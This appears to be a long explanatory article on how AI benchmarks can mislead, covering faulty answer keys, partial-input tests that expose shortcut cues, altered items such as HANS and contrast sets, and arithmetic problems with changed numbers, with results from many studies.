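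*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied how often a model is right when it keeps giving the same answer. Participants in a graduate computer science course put difficult questions to three models from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts for 77% of the questions. That answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Agreement between attempts was still a weak positive sign of correctness for every model. In a smaller comparison, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models. All the GPT models in the study are now old.

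*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports similar results for medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, 79.0% were wrong. Some of these errors may be faults in the keys, since the researchers used the keys to decide which answers were wrong. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain all the MedXpertQA errors, because the key would have to be wrong on about four in five of those questions.

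Outside information can help when another vote does not. In the same study, researchers retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the question again. Across the three benchmarks, the models abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Telling them only to argue against their answer changed none of 746 answers. The models kept most of their wrong answers even with the retrieved evidence, so people would still have to review many of them.

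Nananukul and Kejriwal audited the answer keys of medical benchmarks in November 2026. They had tested twelve models from six providers on 3,076 questions, and no model matched the key on 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. One question was whether the Barthel index, which measures how well a patient manages everyday activities, is adequate on its own for measuring outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no".

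Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked these 107 keys. It also checked the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and, for comparison, 60 that every model had answered correctly. After a second review, 125 of its flags remained.

| Questions | Checked | Flags that stood | Wrong key | Outdated key | Another answer also defensible | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
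| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 flagged questions had plainly wrong keys, and half were ambiguous. The auditing model supported the consensus on 59 of the 94 questions with a strong consensus against the key. Removing all 125 questions left the order of the twelve models essentially unchanged.

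No doctor reviewed these flags, and Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that clinicians do so. The auditing model may share mistakes with the models it checked. It would then miss those mistakes in the answer key, and the other models would have earned marks for them. The 60 clean questions offer limited reassurance. Even if the auditor recognised every fault, by the rule of three up to 5% of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models solved, or about 72, could have faulty keys.

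### Checks that do not rely on a consensus

Truong and colleagues at Stanford University use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to look for faults in benchmarks. Their 2025 paper, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, as people do whenever they rank models by average score. If it does, models with more of that ability should do better on each question. A question that the strongest models get wrong and the weakest get right is therefore suspicious, even though the models do not agree on an answer.

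The researchers calculate several statistics of this kind and flag questions that fall outside the expected range. They tried the method on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged for expert review proved faulty. Its main weakness is the assumption that a test measures a single ability. If a few questions on a mathematics test depend mostly on careful reading, they may look faulty because they rank the models differently from the rest.

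Comparing the official answers to repeated questions can reveal errors without using any models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses questions from Taiwanese examinations, some of which appeared in more than one year. The official keys for repeated questions agreed 99.91% of the time, or in all but about one case in 1,160. The researchers had to define repeats carefully, because six different questions about mechanical ventilation began with the same text. They treat the rate of disagreement as a minimum error rate, because the comparison cannot detect a mistake that an examining body makes every year.

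### Correct keys and shortcuts

A perfect answer key would not show how a model reached its answers. Models A and B in the earlier example both scored 95% even though every answer in the key was correct. Similarly, the pictures of cartons with a Chinese watermark were correctly labeled, so people auditing ImageNet's labels had no reason to flag them.

A careless audit can make a shortcut harder to detect. Suppose auditors used Model B, which always follows the cue, to search for wrong keys. B's answers would differ from the key on exactly the 500 items where the cue misleads, which are the only items that can tell the two models apart. If the auditors deleted those items without having people check them, B's score would rise from 95% to 100%, while A's would stay at about 95%.

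The Stanford method could flag the same items if the shortcut was common. When a cue agrees with the key often enough, models that use it have the highest average scores. These models then miss the items on which the cue misleads, while lower-scoring models get them right, and the method treats that pattern as suspicious.

People who check each flag can avoid this loss, because they will see that the keys are right and keep the items. If a model confidently contradicts the correct key on hundreds of items, they also have a good chance of finding the cue by comparing those items.

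## Tests with needed information removed

Researchers can look for cues in a large dataset without reading it. In a partial-input test, they withhold something a person would need, such as the picture in a question about a picture, and count how many items a model still gets right. If the model scores clearly higher than it would by always giving the most common answer, either the rest of the input contains cues or the model had already learned the answers.

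The result is also a lower bound on what a shortcut can score. If one model gets 70% without the pictures, another model's 70% with the pictures is no evidence that the second model can interpret them.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

Many partial-input tests use natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. Someone who saw only the hypothesis would have no basis for an answer.

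That pair comes from the instructions for SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs. Paid online workers read captions of photographs and wrote a hypothesis of each kind for each caption. A later dataset, MNLI, used the same method with more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone calls.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used single words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it chose the right answer for 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right about 35% of the time.

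The cues came from the workers' habits. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose that the caption left open. To write a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Mentioning a cat was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment, and both ideas appear in an example in the instructions that every worker read.

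Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Without the premises, their model did better than always guessing the most common answer on six datasets, but no better on the other four. It scored 69% on SNLI. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published result with the premises was 80.6%. A program had converted that dataset from another language task, so careless workers are not the only source of cues.

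Gururangan and colleagues also divided SNLI's test pairs into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But the classifier got every pair in the second group wrong by definition, so the better model must have used something the classifier didn't to get nearly three-quarters of them right.

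### Language models without the nouns

The models in those tests had learned the cues from each benchmark's own training examples. A modern language model may instead do well on an item with needed information removed because the original was in its pretraining data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to separate the two explanations.

In November 2026, they tested eight language models and, for comparison, smaller models trained on the task, such as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In their main test, a program deleted every noun from both sentences, so the premise about the dogs would become "Two are running through a". In earlier experiments like this, people had found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label.

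Since the models' scores on intact items differed, the researchers calculated how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_pert is the score on damaged items, s_clean is the score on intact ones, and c is the score expected from guessing. R is 100 if the damage doesn't lower the score and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% on items with the nouns removed. Since guessing among three answers gets 33.3%, R is 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72.

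The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, whose builders had asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. This left fewer easy cues.

| Model | MNLI, intact | R without nouns | ANLI, intact | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a larger version for ANLI) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
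| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger kept 70% on MNLI and the smaller kept 68%.

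Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept almost as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. It was tested on only the first 400 items of each benchmark, so this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

When nouns were removed, many models also began to favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%, and its R calculated from raw accuracy was only 22. The researchers therefore subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest, which raised R to 49. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so the R values for those models may be too low.

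### Contamination checks and new items

MNLI dates from 2018 and is widely available, so contamination seemed a plausible reason for the difference between the benchmarks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for it in three ways. They hid a word in each item and asked a model to restore it, they measured how well two models predicted an item's least likely words, and they searched OLMo's published pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the items. None of these checks suggested more contamination of MNLI than of ANLI. The search found text from the premises of about 72% of items in ANLI's first two rounds, which use passages from Wikipedia, but only 21% of items in MNLI.

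The researchers also compared the loss on items whose premises they had found with the loss on the other items, across 80 combinations of model, benchmark and kind of damage. Seven differences were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and the seven went in both directions.

Cues explained the results better, at least for three of the models. When the researchers removed nouns from MNLI, the two OLMo models and Qwen3.8 lost less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could answer than on other items. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the same models lost more accuracy on the items the classifier could answer. The hosted models showed no such consistent pattern on MNLI.

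To rule out memorisation, the researchers made 368 new items. The premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the experiment wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items on which every label matched. The final set had 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without those cues, and 52 that paired sentences from different versions of a Wikipedia article.

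| What the models saw | Measure | MNLI-style items | Items without the known cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences intact | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Everything except nouns | R | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | R | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the other items when the nouns were removed. In the last test, which left only nouns and verbs, this result reversed for all seven models that took it. If the other items had simply been more sensitive to missing words, the models would have done worse on them in both tests. Memorisation cannot explain the pattern either, because none of the items existed when developers trained the models.

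The models also scored 93–98% on intact items without the known cues. They could therefore work out the relation between two sentences without those cues, even though they relied on cues when the nouns were missing. The intact items were fairly easy, because the researchers had discarded any that a volunteer labelled differently or flagged as faulty.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe several limitations. Their search covered the pretraining data of an earlier OLMo version and could detect only exact matches. The other models' training data are unpublished, so those models may still have memorised parts of MNLI. Most new items had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The two styles also differed in other ways, such as hypothesis length.

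Using language models as writers could have introduced new cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by language models also contain cues to the answer, and that different models seem to write in similar ways. The new items without the known cues may therefore contain cues that nobody has identified. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI got 41.9% of these items right, compared with 65.5% of the MNLI-style items.

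A model can answer some questions without the evidence because it already knows the subject. The researchers tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence. Without the passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier given only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer, so the models had probably learned the medical facts in pretraining rather than using clues in the wording. A high BioASQ score is therefore reasonable evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence that a model has understood the passages.

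### Multiple-choice questions without the question

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can withhold the question and show only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models given only the options scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without being given the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing would score 10%. A language model wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognise.

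Even after a benchmark is repaired, a model can sometimes answer it without the information it should need. In an earlier version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the right answer was often the odd one out. Its builders then released a version with two options per question, but a trained model still chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the question.

These results may be less damning than they seem, because a model can also answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) studied the reasoning that models wrote when they had only the options. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% right from the options alone.

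Some of the reasoning was shallow. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

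More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. In the ARC examples where a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% of the time when its answer was wrong. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, although the models' reasoning here passed three standard checks.

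*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically tests multiple-choice questions for shortcuts. Three models answer from the options alone, then guess the question. A language model then judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the original question. The program reports a shortcut only if the models chose the right option but guessed a different question.

The researchers applied it to samples from twelve benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the models chose the correct answer 83% of the time without seeing the question, but only 6% of the items counted as shortcuts. The share was 12% for MMLU and a little over a fifth for SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models, and GPT-5's average score fell only from 87.8% to 87.7%.

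The 6% may be too low, because a model could also guess the right question if it had memorized the item in training. The same program searched the web and found 47% of the TruthfulQA items there. The judge was also imperfect, and its verdicts matched people's shortcut labels on 82% of the labelled items. Still, the gap between 83% and 6% is too large for options-only accuracy to serve as a count of faulty questions.

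### Image questions without the image

The same problem is common in questions about images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) dates the concern to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on an early benchmark could answer from the questions alone. The benchmark's builders had to balance it so that guessing "yes" or "no" would no longer help.

Recent models still do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept an average of 70–80% of their original accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, and in medical cases they tended to report diseases.

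That percentage isn't adjusted for guessing, so it looks worse than the R values for sentence pairs. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 43.8% without them. It kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its above-chance performance. The gap between these two measures is greater for yes-or-no questions, since a model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing without them.

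More than half of GPT-5.1's above-chance performance on MicroVQA required no image. The models also did better when the researchers left out the image without comment than when they said it was missing and asked for a guess. Testers who ask for a guess in this way may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on nearly 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every leading image model they compared and scored more than 10% above radiologists on average. A model could therefore get the best score without seeing an X-ray. The comparison doesn't show that the other models relied on the benchmark's cues, because they had not necessarily trained on it.

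Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the tested models can answer without the image. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and the three models' scores with images fell from 62–69% to 15–23%, which is close to guessing. These low scores don't show that the models couldn't interpret the images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so the filter removes many sound questions by luck. It also removes questions a model could answer either from the image or from what it knows. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

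Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate what a model already knew from what it learns from cues in a benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until the model has been tested on every part. Any gain over its score before training shows how much it learned from patterns in the other questions.

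| Benchmark | Score without images, before training | After training on the other questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (basic visual skills) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

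VSI-Bench and CV-Bench had strong cues that a program could learn. For example, the answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. MMMU had few such cues, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

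Learnable cues can make training look more useful than it is. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 extra questions in VSI-Bench's format, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first figure might think the model had become much better at judging space.

The latest results vary so widely between tasks that a single average for "visual understanding" would hide the differences. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a November study using 960 questions, models scored 57–94% with the images and 49–60% without, so the best model gained at least 34 points from seeing the images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed scores on three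 tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others.

Video benchmarks have similar problems. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5 scored 57.1% on the MMVU benchmark without any video. On VideoMME, a text-only model scored 45.0%, higher than two older video models scored with the videos.

### Whether models use the shortcut when they see everything

A partial-input test forces a model to answer without some of the information, and the model may behave differently when it has all of it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person will cheat if shown only part of each example, but may learn to do the task properly if shown the whole example.

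To test this, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI and a related dataset without removing the cues. They then picked pairs that a simpler model could answer from cues, and rewrote the context to change the right answer while keeping the sentence with the cues the same. One hypothesis was about a girl riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking an ox through a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her across the Sahara, which entailed it.

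A model that used only the hypothesis would have given the old answer every time. Across 600 edited examples, RoBERTa got 75–90% right on seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% on the eighth, neutral pairs that had become entailments. A simpler model that saw both sentences but relied on short word sequences scored only 16% on the edited SNLI pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input test is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, not proof that they are.

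The earlier study tested one model, RoBERTa, on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some models rely on partial-input cues even when given the full input, depending on the task and the data. The objection is therefore logically sound, but nobody can assume that a particular model behaves like RoBERTa.

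Comparing a model's answers with and without the image cannot settle whether the model used the image either. If the answers match, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have used it and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point and therefore looks for evidence in the model's internal states. A tester who has only the answers needs items where the image and the cue point to different answers.

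### Cues that a partial-input test misses

A dataset can contain cues even if a partial-input model fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this by adding one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F) in SNLI. A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction, and the other six combinations worked in a similar way. Each code word appeared equally often with all three answers, so neither sentence alone gave any clue to the answer. A model that saw both could get every answer right from the code words, without understanding any English.

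They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. The extra word let it solve about 15% of the pairs it had missed. For example, it correctly answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis was about a crying boy and the extra word was "camera". Children in the training captions often smiled at cameras, so the guess was reasonable, but the model was not given what the premise said this boy was doing.

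A hypothesis-only model cannot detect another cue in SNLI, word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Researchers later built a test called HANS to catch models that rely on such overlap.

The test may also miss cues because the model is too weak or has had no chance to learn them. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues did no better on the SICK dataset than always giving the most common answer, although earlier researchers had found that negation and word overlap strongly predicted the dataset's answers. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, an untrained text-only model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. After training on the other questions, it gained 13.6 points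 on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

*RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, reports that the accuracy of several existing models fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they were given the multiple-choice questions without the images. Most image benchmarks do worse on this test, and the result rules out text cues that those models could already use. A text-only model trained on the benchmark's own questions, like the one that beat the radiologists on chest X-rays, would be a harder test.

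## Tests with items changed so that a shortcut fails

An altered item is a test item changed so that a shortcut and the intended method give different answers. Unlike an item in a partial-input test, it includes everything a person would need to answer it, so missing information cannot explain a model's wrong answer.

### One pair worked through

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise entails the hypothesis. A model could work this out from the grammar, or it could answer "entailment" because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". The premise still contains every word of the hypothesis, but no longer entails it.

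| | Original pair | Altered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Entailment | Not entailment |
| Model that uses the grammar | Entailment | Not entailment |
| Model that goes by shared words | Entailment | Entailment |

The model that relies on shared words gets 100% on pairs like the original and 0% on the altered ones. But scoring only the altered pairs would create a new shortcut, since a model that always answered "not entailment" would get them all right. Many researchers therefore give credit only if a model gets both versions right. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 0%, and one that tosses a coin for each version scores 25% on average.

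### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS around three shortcuts they expected models to learn from MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which online workers wrote the hypotheses.

| Shortcut | Rule | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
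| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

These rules work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 pairs in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it fails. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by adding a crude rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

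The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five on which it works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together, so that no hypothesis would look false just because it was absurd. They tested four models trained on MNLI. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut works | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
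|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's average accuracy over all of HANS was about 55%, close to what guessing would give, because it was nearly always right when the shortcuts worked and nearly always wrong when they failed. It did not follow the shortcuts every time, though. Given premises like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", it correctly rejected hypotheses like "The actor saw the doctor" 39% of the time, but it never rejected a hypothesis that only swapped the subject and object.

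McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS, because the models' low scores could mean that the items are hard. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. An earlier study had reported an average of 92% for people on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for ordinary readers. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone cannot explain the models' lopsided errors.

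### Training on the alteration

A model can also pass HANS without becoming much better at the task. The researchers enlarged MNLI's training set by about 8%, adding 30,000 new pairs made in the same way as those in HANS. BERT's score then rose to 100% on every part of HANS, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

Some of what BERT learned from the extra training data carried over to kinds of pair that had been left out of it. Before the extra training, BERT correctly rejected only 8% of inferences like the one from "Probably the artists saw the authors" to "The artists saw the authors". After extra training that included no such pairs, it rejected 84%.

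However, when the researchers left passive sentences that entail their hypotheses out of the extra training but kept those that do not, BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailment". On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the extra training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences whose hypothesis did not follow, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

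A high score on altered items is therefore much better evidence if the model has not trained on that kind of alteration.

### Contrast sets

HANS can detect only the shortcuts its builders thought of. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, started from real test items instead. Experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, made small edits that would normally change the right answer. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

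One of the ten datasets, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. A true sentence about two chow dogs facing each other becomes false if an expert changes "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or replaces one of the photographs. The experts wrote their changes without consulting a model, because items chosen to defeat one model may be a poor test of others. Most changes took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took about a week of work or less.

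Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) illustrates this with a question about which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species. Changing "more" to "less" reverses the answer, so a model that had only learned to connect "Marsilea" with "more" would fail the set.

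The models in the table were among the best of their time.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Changed items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
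| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| English parsing | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

A low consistency figure should be read alongside accuracy, which it cannot exceed. Each IMDb set has two reviews. The model got 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the changed reviews right, so its consistency had to be between 78.0% and 84.2%. The observed 77.8% is at the bottom of that range, allowing for slight differences in the reviews counted, so the model hardly ever got both reviews in a set wrong. When it failed a set, it usually gave the same answer to both reviews, as it would if it relied on words that the experts had left in place.

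The parsing result is similar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it almost never changed its analysis when the end of the sentence required it. Three-word combinations like "demanded talks with" are rare, so an ordinary test set would probably not have exposed the problem.

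Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other members of the group had written. On the changed IMDb reviews, people lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6. On ROPES, a test of applying a described principle to a new situation, people lost 3.0 points and the model 15.2. On Quoref, a test of identifying whom or what a passage refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1. Almost half of the model's loss on Quoref may therefore reflect harder questions.

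A contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule but cannot confirm that it has the right one, because nobody can write every possible change. Passing is still some evidence that it has the right rule, since each change that would have defeated a plausible shortcut makes that shortcut a less likely explanation of the model's success.

### Sorting existing data so that cues mislead

Writing new items takes experts, but a large dataset already contains some items on which its cues mislead. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, used a model to find these items. They removed them from the training set and kept only such items in the test set, so that a model is trained on items where the cues nearly always help and tested on items where they mislead.

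Three methods were tried for finding the misleading items. The first picked items that a hypothesis-only model did poorly on. The second grouped items that a trained model represented similarly, then picked those whose answer differed from the most common answer in their group. The third picked items for which a model gave the right answer a low probability throughout its training.

The table shows the accuracy of a large version of RoBERTa on MNLI.

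| Test items | Trained on all the data | Trained without the misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Hard for a hypothesis-only model | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Answer unusual among similar items | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| Hard throughout training | 59.9% | 51.7% |

The fall from 90.4% to 71.9% is ambiguous, because items with unusual answers may be harder than others, and some may have the wrong answer in the key. The further fall from 71.9% to 50.5% is better evidence, because the two models were tested on the same items and differed only in their training data. The second model's training set was also about a fifth smaller, but training on a random sample of that size still gave 71.9% accuracy.

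The second model scored only 2 points lower on the whole test set. A developer who saw that score would have little reason to suspect that the model had learned to rely more heavily on cues.

The effect was stronger on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy on items with unusual answers fell from 73.5% to 31.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reif and Schwartz found that returning a few of the removed items to the training set helped a lot, but further gains required returning many more. Standard methods for making models ignore cues helped little or not at all.

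### Arithmetic problems with new numbers

A benchmark's questions may have been in a language model's pretraining data, so changing their details can also test for memorised answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in each problem 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. The new numbers stayed close to the original range, and each problem still took the same steps to solve.

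Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their scores on the 50 new versions. Contamination is a plausible reason. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The losses varied by model and were negligible for both GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, but an imperfect solver's occasional slips would produce a spread at least as large. One model's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and another's were about 15 points apart. If a solver had an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and its best and worst scores over 50 such tests would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread does show that these models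 had no reliable procedure for every problem, but an accuracy of 80% already shows that.

In another experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini was the worst affected by such remarks, and its score fell by more than 65%. The score of o1-preview, one of the strongest models then available, also clearly fell.

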